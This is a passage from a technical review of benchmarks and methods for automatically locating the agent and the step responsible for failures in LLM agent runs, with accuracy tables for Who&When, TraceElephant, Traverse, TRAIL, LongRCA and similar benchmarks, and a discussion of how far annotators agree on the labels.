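Seeing the correct answer helps judges name the step more than it helps them name the agent. Without it, the all-at-once method's agent accuracy fell by only two or three points, but the step-by-step method's step accuracy on the short part fell from 25.5% to 15.3%. This is below the random baseline in the table, and Zhang and colleagues reported that some methods did worse than chance.

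That 19% baseline looks too high, though. A random guess in a nine-step log is right 11% of the time, so an average of 19% would require many much shorter logs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the random score on the same 126 logs at 11.9%. By that figure, GPT-4o without the answer did slightly better than chance on the short part, but still poorly.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted logs into five bands by length. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and step accuracy fell faster than agent accuracy. For the step-by-step procedure, simple arithmetic explains part of the decline. If a judge wrongly objects to a sound step with probability f and recognizes the decisive one with probability h, and if these judgments are independent, its chance of being exactly right when the error is at step t is

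(1 − f)^(t−1) × h.

A judge with f = 5% and h = 80% would find an error at step 5 about 65% of the time, but an error at step 30 only 18% of the time. The judge is equally accurate on each step in both cases, but it has 29 chances to stop too early when the error is at step 30, compared with four when it is at step 5.

In a hybrid method, the judge reads the whole log to name the agent, then goes through the log step by step, considering only that agent's steps as candidates. This removes many chances for a false alarm, but if the judge has picked the wrong agent, it will also pick the wrong step. The hybrid found the step more often than either procedure alone, but it used about 149,000 tokens, nearly nine times as many as asking once. Zhang and colleagues also tried two stronger reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and neither was accurate enough for practical use.

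### Frontier models in 2026

Judges have improved considerably since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When:

| Model | Agent, short part (%) | Step, short part (%) | Agent, long part (%) | Step, long part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
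| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

These five models presumably worked step by step, since the published figures for the small open models in the same comparison come from that procedure. GPT-4o's step accuracy with it was 25.5% on the short logs and 7.0% on the long ones. The newer models are roughly twice as accurate on short logs and four to five times as accurate on long ones, but the best of them still misses the labeled step in about half the short logs and six out of ten long ones.

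On long logs, these models often name the right agent but miss the step. When a model named the right agent, it also named the right step in 74 to 82% of cases on short logs, but in only 42 to 53% on long ones. Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 long logs and the right step in 10 of those.

High agent accuracy on the long part is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge can apparently achieve it largely by knowing which agents tend to fail. Magentic-One uses the same team in every run, and some of its agents fail much more often than others. Chen and colleagues found that agents working directly with websites or code accounted for around half the failures in their own benchmark, and that the pattern in Who&When was similar. Blaming the web-browsing agent every time would probably do far better than the 12% expected from random guessing. In Zheng, Wu and colleagues' tests, Gemma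 4B, a small open model, named the right agent in 60.7% of the long logs but the right step in only 7.1%.

The sample is small. Every figure for the short part is a multiple of 1/63 and every figure for the long part is a multiple of 1/28, so the models apparently judged only about half the logs. On the long part, each log is worth 3.6 percentage points. Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 of these logs and Opus 5 in 10, and the whole range of scores, from 25.0% to 39.3%, is a difference of 4 logs. A 95% confidence interval around Opus 4.8's 39.3% runs from about 24% to 58%. These results support the conclusion that the newest judges are well ahead of GPT-4o, but they don't support ranking the newest judges against each other.

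In tests by Zheng, Wu and colleagues, the frontier models found the decisive step in 7 to 11 of the 28 long logs, while the best of the seven small models found it in 3. Despite this gap, they are less optimistic about the progress, writing that the closed models only modestly outperform much smaller open ones on the long part and that model size has no clear benefit. Size does seem to matter little among the small models, where the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 22.2% on the short part and the 7-billion version scored 12.7%. That may have little to do with judging, because a weak model that tends to name early steps can score higher than a stronger one that doesn't. According to *ReCast*, a rule that always names the first step scores 16.1% on the short part. Simple probes of small models' internal activations also suggest that the activations may hold more information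 about the failure than the models give in their answers.

Zhao and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on all 126 short logs. Besides language-model judges, they included programs that don't read the text as such, for example one that ranks steps by how many later steps depend on them. Depending on the method, the top-ranked step was the labeled one in 6 to 57 runs (4.8% to 45.2%), so some methods did worse than random guessing.

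CatchBench gives an interval with every comparison and declares a winner only when the data support one, which is sensible with so few logs. A judge that is right on 57 of 126 logs has a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 54%, and all five frontier results for the short part fall inside it. Two judges that read the same logs can be compared more precisely than these separate intervals suggest, because the comparison depends only on the logs where exactly one of them is right. Even so, a lead of a few points on Who&When is very weak evidence that one judge is better.

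### A larger benchmark with injected errors

A bigger benchmark needs many more labels, but labeling natural failures by hand is slow, and annotators are unsure about some of them. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoid hand labeling by creating the failures. They replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, introduce an error there, and use that step as the label. They made 12,326 failed runs this way, based on 26 existing benchmarks with tasks involving text, images and video.

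Each run in *Who&When Pro* has one injected error. According to the dataset card, a judge has to identify the responsible agent, the step and the kind of error, choosing from 17 kinds in six categories. These include misreading an image, inventing a fact, stopping too soon, handing a job to the wrong agent and relying too much on another agent's work. Some runs have only one agent. In one, the agent moves through a simulated house to put a cellphone in a desk. Its label places the error at step 6 and leaves the agent blank.

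*ReCast* has results for three recent models on the text runs, next to results for Who&When. The figures are exact step accuracy, averaged over three repetitions:

| Judge or rule | Who&When, short part (%) | Who&When, long part (%) | Who&When Pro, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first step | 16.1 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Random step | 16.4 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all at once | 26.6 | 3.4 | 21.1 |
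| Qwen3.5-27B, step by step | 32.3 | 17.2 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, all at once | 22.0 | 10.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, step by step | 29.8 | 21.3 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 27.4 | 18.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | 63.6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna does clearly worse on Who&When than the related models Sol and Terra did in tests by Zheng, Wu and colleagues. The set-up differs as well as the model, since *ReCast* allows only steps taken by a model as possible answers and uses nearly all the logs.

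On Who&When Pro, judges that read the whole run at once are barely better than chance, and Qwen3.5-27B is worse. The same judges are right in more than 60% of runs when they read step by step.

How the benchmark was built probably explains much of this gap. Every step before the injected error comes from a run that succeeded, so the first step that looks wrong is usually the labeled one. A step-by-step judge stops there. An all-at-once judge also reads the later steps, and may pick one where the damage becomes obvious. Natural failures, by contrast, often contain early slips that did no harm, like the misread date, and a step-by-step judge can mistake one of these for the decisive error.

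A score of 64% on Who&When Pro can't be compared directly with 32% on the short part of Who&When. A random guess is right about a quarter of the time on Who&When Pro's text runs, so each run must offer only a few candidate steps. Injected errors may also leave cues that natural ones don't. *ReCast*'s detector, which is trained on a model's internal activations, reaches 91.4% on Who&When Pro but only 45.4% and 33.3% on the two parts of Who&When. Part of that difference arises because the detector was tested on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from it, but on Who&When after training on a separate collection.

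Who&When Pro also has fewer independent cases than runs, because several failures can come from the same successful run. A judge that understands that run may get all of them right, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow. Zhao and colleagues left Who&When Pro out of CatchBench partly because the released data do not identify which runs share an original.

Step-by-step reading also helped outside Who&When Pro. *ReCast* tested the three models on AFTraj-2K, a collection made for catching errors while the agents are still working. The models found the labeled step in 19 to 30% of the failed runs when they read each run all at once, and in 52 to 54% when they read it step by step. On the long part of Who&When, the gain was large for Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash but negligible for GPT-5.6 Luna.

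*LongRCA Bench* has a larger collection of natural failures, with 1,140 runs that contain no injected errors. Its sources include SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. Each label identifies the responsible role and the step where the failure originated. In one run on the forum software NodeBB, the label identifies the agent that edits the code and step 52, where it changed a function for deleting invitation keys but failed to clean up some of the related data.

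### How full records help

Who&When's logs are also limited because they record what each agent produced but not what it received. In the chair example, such a log would show that the pricing agent entered $2,000, but it might not show whether that agent opened last year's price table itself or received the old price from another agent. Which agent is to blame depends on which of these happened. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 logs and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the source of the failure from the outputs alone.

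TraceElephant is a benchmark built to measure how much the missing information matters. A small program sits between the agents and the language model and records every request and response. Each step's record therefore contains the agent's instructions, the messages it could see and any tool results, as well as its output. Each run also comes with information about the whole system, such as the list of agents and the code that connects them. The benchmark has 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, which fixes bugs in software repositories. SWE-Agent is a single agent, so for its runs the judge names a component, such as planning or tool use.

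Chen and colleagues tried the three procedures of Zhang and colleagues and two more in which the judge is an agent. In the first, the judge can list the outputs of all steps and open the full record of any step it finds suspicious. In the second, it can also rerun part of the failed run. It proposes up to three candidate steps. For each one, the system replays the run up to that point, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake, and observes the next three steps. An improvement in the run counts as support for that candidate.

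GPT-4o, their default judge, had these results over the whole benchmark:

| Procedure | Agent, with the correct answer (%) | Step, with the correct answer (%) | Step, without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.2 | 28.1 | 22.7 |
| Step by step | 60.9 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Binary search | 38.9 | 12.9 | 9.1 |
| Judge that opens records | 65.9 | 30.3 | 26.1 |
| Judge that can also rerun steps | 66.7 | 33.3 | 27.6 |

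For the programming tasks, the "correct answer" is the outcome of the software tests.

The judge that opens records found the right step in about 30% of runs. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs, its step accuracy fell to 19%. It fell to 23% when they removed only the information about the system, and to 17% when they removed both. They describe the gain from full records as 76%, which is a relative increase; the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Agent accuracy rose from 54% to 66%, a relative gain of only 22%. With neither inputs nor system information, the all-at-once judge found the agent in 51% of runs and the step in 16%, close to GPT-4o's earlier results on the short part of Who&When.

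So part of the poor performance on Who&When comes from its logs, which omit the agents' inputs, and not from the judges. A developer who runs the system can usually record the inputs, and doing so raised GPT-4o's step accuracy by more than any prompt change except the switch away from binary search or step-by-step reading. How much current frontier models would gain is unknown, because Chen and colleagues' comparison stops at models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Later work also tends to discard the inputs that distinguish TraceElephant. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* uses TraceElephant's multi-agent runs but keeps only the outputs, to match the format of the Who&When logs.

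Rerunning steps added three points of step accuracy, or about seven runs out of 220. Without the correct answer, the judge that could rerun steps lost 5.7 points, slightly more than the 5.4 lost by the all-at-once judge and clearly more than the 4.2 lost by the judge that only opened records. These results give little support to Chen and colleagues' suggestion that rerunning steps can partly make up for a missing correct answer.

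The table also reverses the earlier result for GPT-4o, which now found the step more often when it read the whole record at once. Chen and colleagues think that the longer records overwhelmed the model when it had to read them in growing pieces. The step-by-step score was lowest for SWE-Agent, at 6.8%. *ReCast* found the opposite order for newer models. On TraceElephant's CaptainAgent runs, GPT-5.6 Luna named the right step in 29.4% of cases step by step and 14.9% all at once. On the Magentic-One runs, the figures were 15.9% and 8.2%. Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash also did better step by step.

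These scores are surprisingly low next to GPT-4o's. Given the full records and the correct answer, and reading each run all at once, GPT-4o found the step in 29.4% of the CaptainAgent runs and 25.2% of the Magentic-One runs. A model from 2026 is unlikely to be a worse judge than GPT-4o, so it probably scored lower because it had less information. This makes judges hard to compare across papers, even when they use the same runs. A fair comparison has to show every judge the same information and give the correct answer to all of them or none.

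The position of the error can matter as much as the procedure. Chen and colleagues sorted the labeled steps by their position in the run and split them into three equal groups. For Magentic-One, the judge found 8% of the early errors, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. For CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent, its accuracy was about the same in all three groups. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how Magentic-One works. Its orchestrator may divide the task badly at the start, and the team can then explore and replan for a long time before anything visibly fails. A late error tends to leave a contradiction or a failed action nearby, where the judge can see it.

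## How accurately do judges find the first mistake in long single-agent runs?

Many software agents work alone, so the judge has to identify only the mistaken step, not the agent responsible. The most detailed results come from Traverse, a benchmark that Rahman and colleagues released in September 2026.

### The Traverse benchmark

Traverse contains 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps. In 600 of the runs, agents resolve issues in software repositories, using tasks from SWE-bench and its variants. In 721, they work in a Linux terminal (TerminalBench), and in 102 they analyze biological data (BixBench). Rahman and colleagues took the first two groups from existing collections and generated the third themselves. Their counts are slightly inconsistent, because they say they selected Traverse from a larger corpus that has only 565 SWE-bench runs.

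Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run, using the earlier definition of a mistake as a wrong choice that leads away from a solution. A third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. On BixBench, the annotators also saw suggestions from language-model judges. They were told to check each step themselves, but the suggestions may still have biased some labels toward the judges' answers.

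Among runs with a mistake, the median length on SWE-bench is 23 steps, and the median position of the first mistake is step 14. The corresponding medians are 24 steps and step 7 on TerminalBench, and 9.5 steps and step 2.5 on BixBench.

Each judge received the whole run in one prompt and gave the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step was correct. Rahman and colleagues scored each answer twice. They counted any number other than −1 as a verdict that the run had failed, and they used the number itself to check whether the judge had found the right step. Traverse therefore allows an unusually direct comparison between judging a run and locating its error, because both scores come from the same answers.

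Here, a "failed" run is one that contains a mistake. Agents sometimes solve a task despite a mistake and sometimes fail it without a single identifiable one, so the detection scores below only approximate how well a judge would predict the outcome of a software test.

### Software repositories

These are the results on SWE-bench. The first three columns of numbers cover the 306 runs with a mistake, and the last three cover all 600 runs. Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed mistakes.

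| Judge | Exact step (%) | Within 3 steps (%) | Mean error (steps) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 7.6 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 6.9 | 60.9 | 82.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 10.7 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 11.2 | 65.3 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
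| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 14.3 | 66.0 | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Always report a mistake | – | – | – | 51.0 | 100 | 67.5 |

GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs but identified the right step in only 22% of all faulty runs, or about a quarter of those it flagged. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged fewer faulty runs but identified the right step in 38% of those it flagged.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. The gap is real, and the judges are poor at locating mistakes, but they are not very good at detecting them either. The F1 scores make detection look better than it is, because about half the runs contain a mistake and a rule that flags every run without reading it would get an F1 of 67.5. Only GPT-5.5 beats that, by just over two points.

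The judges also fail in opposite ways. Their precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 55% of the runs that contained no mistake, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 17% of them but missed more than two-thirds of the faulty runs. A developer using GPT-5.5 would therefore spend much of the time searching sound runs for errors.

The prompt may explain some of Opus 4.6's "no mistake" answers. It told judges to count a step as an error only if it contributed to a wrong outcome or prevented a solution. The annotators' definition does not state this condition as strictly. In the larger corpus, software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs where they made a mistake. If the benchmark's runs are similar, a judge that followed the prompt literally could reasonably answer "no mistake" for many runs that the annotators marked as faulty.

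Accepting answers within three steps of the label more than doubles GPT-5.5's score, to 48.7%. Agents often make another error right after the first, so a judge that misses the first mistake can still pick a step close to it. But a three-step tolerance covers seven steps, almost a third of a median-length run, so some of these answers would be close by luck.

### Terminal work

The TerminalBench results cover 541 runs with a mistake and 180 without:

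| Judge | Exact step (%) | Within 3 steps (%) | Mean error (steps) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32.3 | 53.5 | 6.7 | 78.6 | 97.8 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.2 | 54.2 | 7.1 | 82.8 | 93.3 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.9 | 53.2 | 7.4 | 80.6 | 97.0 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 46.8 | 8.0 | 79.3 | 92.1 | 85.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 8.6 | 84.5 | 92.2 | 88.2 |
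| Qwen 3.5-397B | 22.7 | 39.9 | 8.9 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 82.4 |
| Always report a mistake | – | – | – | 75.0 | 100 | 85.7 |

Detection looks far more reliable here than on SWE-bench mainly because three-quarters of the runs contain a mistake. The best judge scores only 2.5 points higher than a rule that flags every run. GPT-5.5 flagged about 80% of the runs that had no mistake.

Opus 4.6's recall rose from 32% on SWE-bench to 92% on the terminal tasks, where it also flagged about half the sound runs. It is therefore misleading to call one model lenient and another strict without naming the task. The change fits the explanation based on the prompt. Agents in the larger corpus solved only 19% of the terminal tasks on which they had made a mistake, so a judge looking for mistakes that led to failure would find far more of them here.

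On TerminalBench, all six judges flagged most of the faulty runs, but they named the right step in only 27 to 34% of those they flagged. Their weakness there was therefore almost entirely in choosing the step. On SWE-bench, they also missed many faulty runs.

### Bioinformatics

BixBench has much shorter runs, and the judges found the step far more often:

| Judge | Exact step (%) | Within 3 steps (%) | Mean error (steps) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
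|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.9 | 81.6 | 1.8 | 67.4 | 81.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 52.6 | 84.2 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 81.6 | 1.9 | 85.7 | 63.2 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5 | 76.3 | 2.1 | 100 | 57.9 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.8 | 84.2 | 2.2 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 65.8 |
| Always report a mistake | – | – | – | 37.3 | 100 | 54.3 |

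On BixBench, judges detect faulty runs clearly better than a rule that flags every run, and when they correctly flag one, they usually name the right step too. GPT-5.5 did so for 80% of the faulty runs it flagged. But only 38 BixBench runs contain a mistake. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 24 of them (63.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 77%).

The tolerance scores on BixBench are probably too high. Gemini 3 Flash named a step in only 63.2% of the faulty runs, yet 81.6% of its answers count as within three steps of the mistake. The scoring probably treats −1, the answer for "no mistake", as a position just before step 0. A judge that answers −1 would then get credit for being close whenever the first mistake is at step 0, 1 or 2. The same rule would also affect the mean errors. On SWE-bench, much of Opus 4.6's average error of 14.3 steps would come from runs where it named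 no step.

Rahman and colleagues plausibly attribute the higher scores on BixBench to shorter runs, but the subject and the agents differ too. Most judges located more mistakes on TerminalBench than on SWE-bench, even though TerminalBench runs are slightly longer. The position of the mistake may also matter, since the first mistake tends to come much earlier on TerminalBench. Rahman and colleagues also found that, within each domain, the judges' errors were largest on the longest runs. If they measured errors as distance in steps, this is weak evidence that length makes mistakes harder to find, because a wrong guess can be further off in a longer run.

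They also conclude that larger models are no better at locating failures. The open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5 beat Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench, so leading commercial models are not always better judges. But the sizes of the commercial models are not public, and six judges are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training and strictness. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this task, did better than the larger judges, which is stronger evidence that training matters.

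### Other benchmarks of long runs

Several other groups have tested judges on long runs, but they differed in which errors they wanted found. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had annotators mark every error in 148 runs. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, marked the incorrect steps in coding runs and released them as CodeTraceBench. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, looked for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. In *LongRCA Bench*, annotators looked for the earliest decisive error that was still unrepaired at the end of the run.

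The table shows how judges did with a plain prompt. For the AgentRx benchmark, it covers only the τ-bench part, in which a single agent handles requests from a simulated retail customer.

| Benchmark | Length of runs | Judge | Measure | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, research questions | 287,000 tokens on average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Location accuracy | 54.6 |
| TRAIL, coding | 617,000 tokens on average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Location accuracy | 23.8 |
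| CodeTraceBench | 20 to 44 steps on average, depending on the agent software | GPT-5 | F1 over incorrect steps | 18.8 |
| AgentRx, τ-bench part | Median 36 steps | GPT-5 | Exact step | 29.9 |
| LongRCA-Mini | About 160 steps on average | GPT-5.6 Sol | Exact step | 17.0 |

Only the last two scores are exact step accuracy as Rahman and colleagues measure it, and those two are based on different definitions of the step to find.

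TRAIL's 148 runs contain 841 labeled errors, each with a type and a location. The location is a span, which is one logged operation such as a model call or a tool call. The research runs use a manager agent and a search agent, while the coding runs use a single agent. Deshpande and colleagues added restrictions to the coding runs, such as limits on output length, to make mistakes more likely.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that the location score is the share of the judge's reported errors that fall on a labeled span, so a judge can score well by reporting one obvious error and missing five others. Across both parts, 575 of the 1,987 spans contain an error, so picking spans at random would give a score of about 29%. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that on the research runs but not on the coding runs. When it also had to give the right type of error, its score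 fell to 18.3% on the research runs and 5.0% on the coding runs.

Three of the eight models, including OpenAI's o3, could not fit the coding runs into their context windows, which limit how much text a model can take in at once. Accuracy also tended to fall as the input got longer, and the correlation between input length and location accuracy was −0.38.

Naagarajan and Streif used TRAIL for a stricter test, in which the judge had to find a single labeled step. GPT-4o never named the exact step, while always guessing the middle step was right in 10% of the research runs and 3% of the coding runs. GPT-4o saw only each step's name, status and attributes, so this result mostly shows that such sparse records are not enough to locate the step.

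Li and colleagues collected 3,326 runs by five models using four kinds of agent software for CodeTraceBench. The annotators worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had caused the problem. Unlike a judge reading only the log, they had the reference solution and could use the original software environment.

A judge has to return a set of incorrect steps, so F1 here is calculated over steps instead of runs. With a plain prompt, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored between 16% and 19%. CodeTracer, which first organizes the run into a tree of actions and their effects, raised all three scores to between 46% and 48%. The gain suggests that errors are harder to find in a plain log. Even with CodeTracer, GPT-5's score fell from 52.7% on easy tasks to 40.1% on hard ones.

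The AgentRx benchmark contains 170 failed runs from four sources. GPT-5 found the critical step in 80.2% of the runs on cloud-service incidents (median length 3 steps), 51.9% of a mixed set (10 steps), 32.6% of the Magentic-One runs (33 steps) and 29.9% of the τ-bench runs (36 steps).

Accuracy falls steadily as runs get longer, but so does the chance of guessing correctly, which is about one in three on a three-step run and one in 36 on a typical τ-bench run. The judge's answer is on average 5.4 steps from the labeled step on τ-bench and 22.5 steps away on Magentic-One, the two sources of long runs. A developer could therefore search outwards from the answer on τ-bench but would get little help from it on Magentic-One. When GPT-5 was given extra evidence about which rules the agent had broken, its accuracy on τ-bench rose to 42.7%, but this is only about five more correct answers because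 the τ-bench part has just 39 runs.

**LongRCA Bench** has the longest runs by step count, with a mean of 156 steps. Many runs involve several roles, so the benchmark doesn't test only single-agent failures. In half the runs, at least 48 steps follow the labeled error.

On all 1,140 runs in *LongRCA Bench*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step in 7.6% of cases when it read the whole run at once. On the SWE-bench Pro runs, which average 287 steps, it was right in only 2 of 128. The best method in the paper, which first retrieves suspicious steps and then compares them with earlier instructions, reached 24.1% overall with the same model. The labels are also less certain on such long runs. Before experts reviewed them, pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step only 40.3% of the time.

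Reading step by step was less accurate (5.3%) than reading the whole run, although it had helped newer models on shorter logs. False alarms may again be the reason, because even a judge that wrongly flagged just 2% of correct steps would reach an error at step 100 only 14% of the time.

Stronger models were tested on LongRCA-Mini, a subset of 200 runs. When given each whole run at once, GPT-5.6 Sol found the step in 17.0% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 11.5% and Kimi K3 in 11.0%. With the retrieval method, the three models reached 28 to 31.5%. The retrieval method also raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 7.5% to 27.0%, a larger gain than from switching to any of the stronger models without retrieval.

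Judges also struggle to find the first error in research agents' runs. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested judges on TELBench, a benchmark of errors in such runs. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 identified the first error in 21.5% of the easier runs and 5.0% of the harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better overall, at 15.7% against GPT-5.4's 14.9%.

### Judges released since Traverse

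In October 2026, Shen and colleagues gave the Traverse prompt to GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, and the older GPT-5.5 and o3. The judges read 57 runs of one coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agent's code failed the tests in 47 of the runs and passed in the other 10.

| Judge | Failed runs with "no mistake" | Successful runs flagged | Same answer in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
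| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 20 |

The newer judges reported a mistake in almost every failed run, but also in most of the successful ones. They flagged all ten successful runs by a second agent. A successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later repaired, so some of these reports may be correct. But a human annotator who used the same definition, without knowing the outcomes, flagged only one of the first ten.

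The GPT-6 judges were much more consistent than the older ones. They also tended to name earlier steps, with a median position 23% of the way through the run, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and Shen and colleagues do not report how often the GPT-6 judges matched the human labels exactly.

Claude Opus 5.5 read the runs as plain pages in random order, as the human annotator did. The two gave the same answer on 15 of 30 failed runs, more often than either agreed with any other judge. This figure can include runs where both found no mistake, so it is not exact step accuracy as used for Traverse. Opus 5.5 found no mistakes in the ten successful runs, but it also found none in 11 of the 30 failed runs, compared with 7 for the human. Opus 4.6 was similarly reluctant to report mistakes on SWE-bench, while the GPT-6 judges report them even more readily than GPT-5.5.

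## How far can the labels and scores be trusted?

The accuracies given so far measure how often a judge picks the labeled step. They mean little if the label marks the wrong step, or if a judge can match it without following the run. Both problems occur, but they are much worse in some benchmarks than in others.

### Do annotators agree on the step?

Zhang and colleagues divided the Who&When logs among three experts, who each marked 15 to 30% of their labels as uncertain. The experts discussed these labels until all three agreed, and then each checked another's labels. The work took the three experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Some mistakes are slow to verify. For example, if an agent failed to find a fact on the web, the annotator has to visit the same pages to see whether the fact was there.

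Often several agents made mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues admit that choosing the most serious mistake can be subjective. Their published disagreement rates cover only the uncertain labels, so they don't show how often two experts working independently would have picked the same step.

MP-Bench, which In, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, has independent labels for the same kind of run. Three experts each read all 289 failed runs of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, which took about 346 hours in total, and could mark any number of steps as causes of the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, each of the other two also marked it about 48% of the time on average.

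Some of this disagreement arises because readers differ on how the agents should have solved the task. In an example from the paper, one reader expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts a plan that starts with code, so they object to different steps.

However, the 16.2% figure probably overstates the disagreement about the decisive error, because nobody asked the experts to identify that error. Two experts can agree on which mistake made the run fail and still mark different minor ones.

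The paper goes further and blames the poor results on Who&When mainly on its single labels rather than on weak judges. To support this, In and colleagues ran each judge three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared this ranking with the experts' votes. Their measure is nDCG, which rewards a judge for putting the steps with the most votes near the top. In its simplest form, if gᵢ is the number of experts who marked the step in place i of the judge's ranking,

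nDCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the best possible ranking.

Suppose three experts read the chair example. All three mark step 5 (the old price table), two mark step 7 (the skipped check) and one marks step 2 (the misread date). A judge that ranks step 7 first and step 5 second, and leaves out step 2, gets 2 + 3/1.58 ≈ 3.9 points out of a possible 4.8, for a score of 0.82. If step 5 is the decisive error, the judge's exact step accuracy on this run would still be zero, because it ranked step 7 first.

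Counting only the top five places, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on the long runs and 0.80 on the short ones, while random rankings scored 0.24 and 0.42. Judges can therefore find steps that experts consider faulty, which is useful to a developer with time to check several steps. But this scoring is too lenient to show that the judges would find the decisive error if the labels were better.

Annotators often disagree even about where the first mistake is. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected model-written solutions to hard physics questions and asked annotators for the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the answer, which they considered a less reliable judgment. In a pilot, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether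 the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, or 64% if a difference of one step was allowed.

The largest source of disagreement was how to treat reasoning in which the model tries an approach and then drops it. Yeadon and colleagues settled this with a rule for the main study of 237 solutions. They then compared the physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. When the physicists and the debate both identified a step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

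Annotators who disagree about a long agent run often pick quite different events. For *LongRCA Bench*, allowing a difference of five steps raised agreement between pairs of annotators only from 40.3% to 50.3%. In 38.1% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts later settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, so the final labels should be better than these figures suggest. Doubtful labels cannot fully explain the judges' poor results on this benchmark, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the labels far less often than the annotators matched each other.

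### When no single action ruined the run

Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one labeled error in 81.1% of 143 TRAIL runs, with an average of four. TRAIL's annotators were looking for every error, so most of these may have been harmless. Still, anyone who wants a single label for such a run has to choose among them.

A harder problem arises when the agent did nothing irreversible. Naagarajan and Streif distinguish a *harmful action*, which makes the goal unreachable, from an *omission*, where the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. An airline agent that cancels the wrong booking and cannot restore it has taken a harmful action. In one of their real examples of an omission, an agent looks up the customer's details, thinks again and transfers the customer to a human without changing the reservation.

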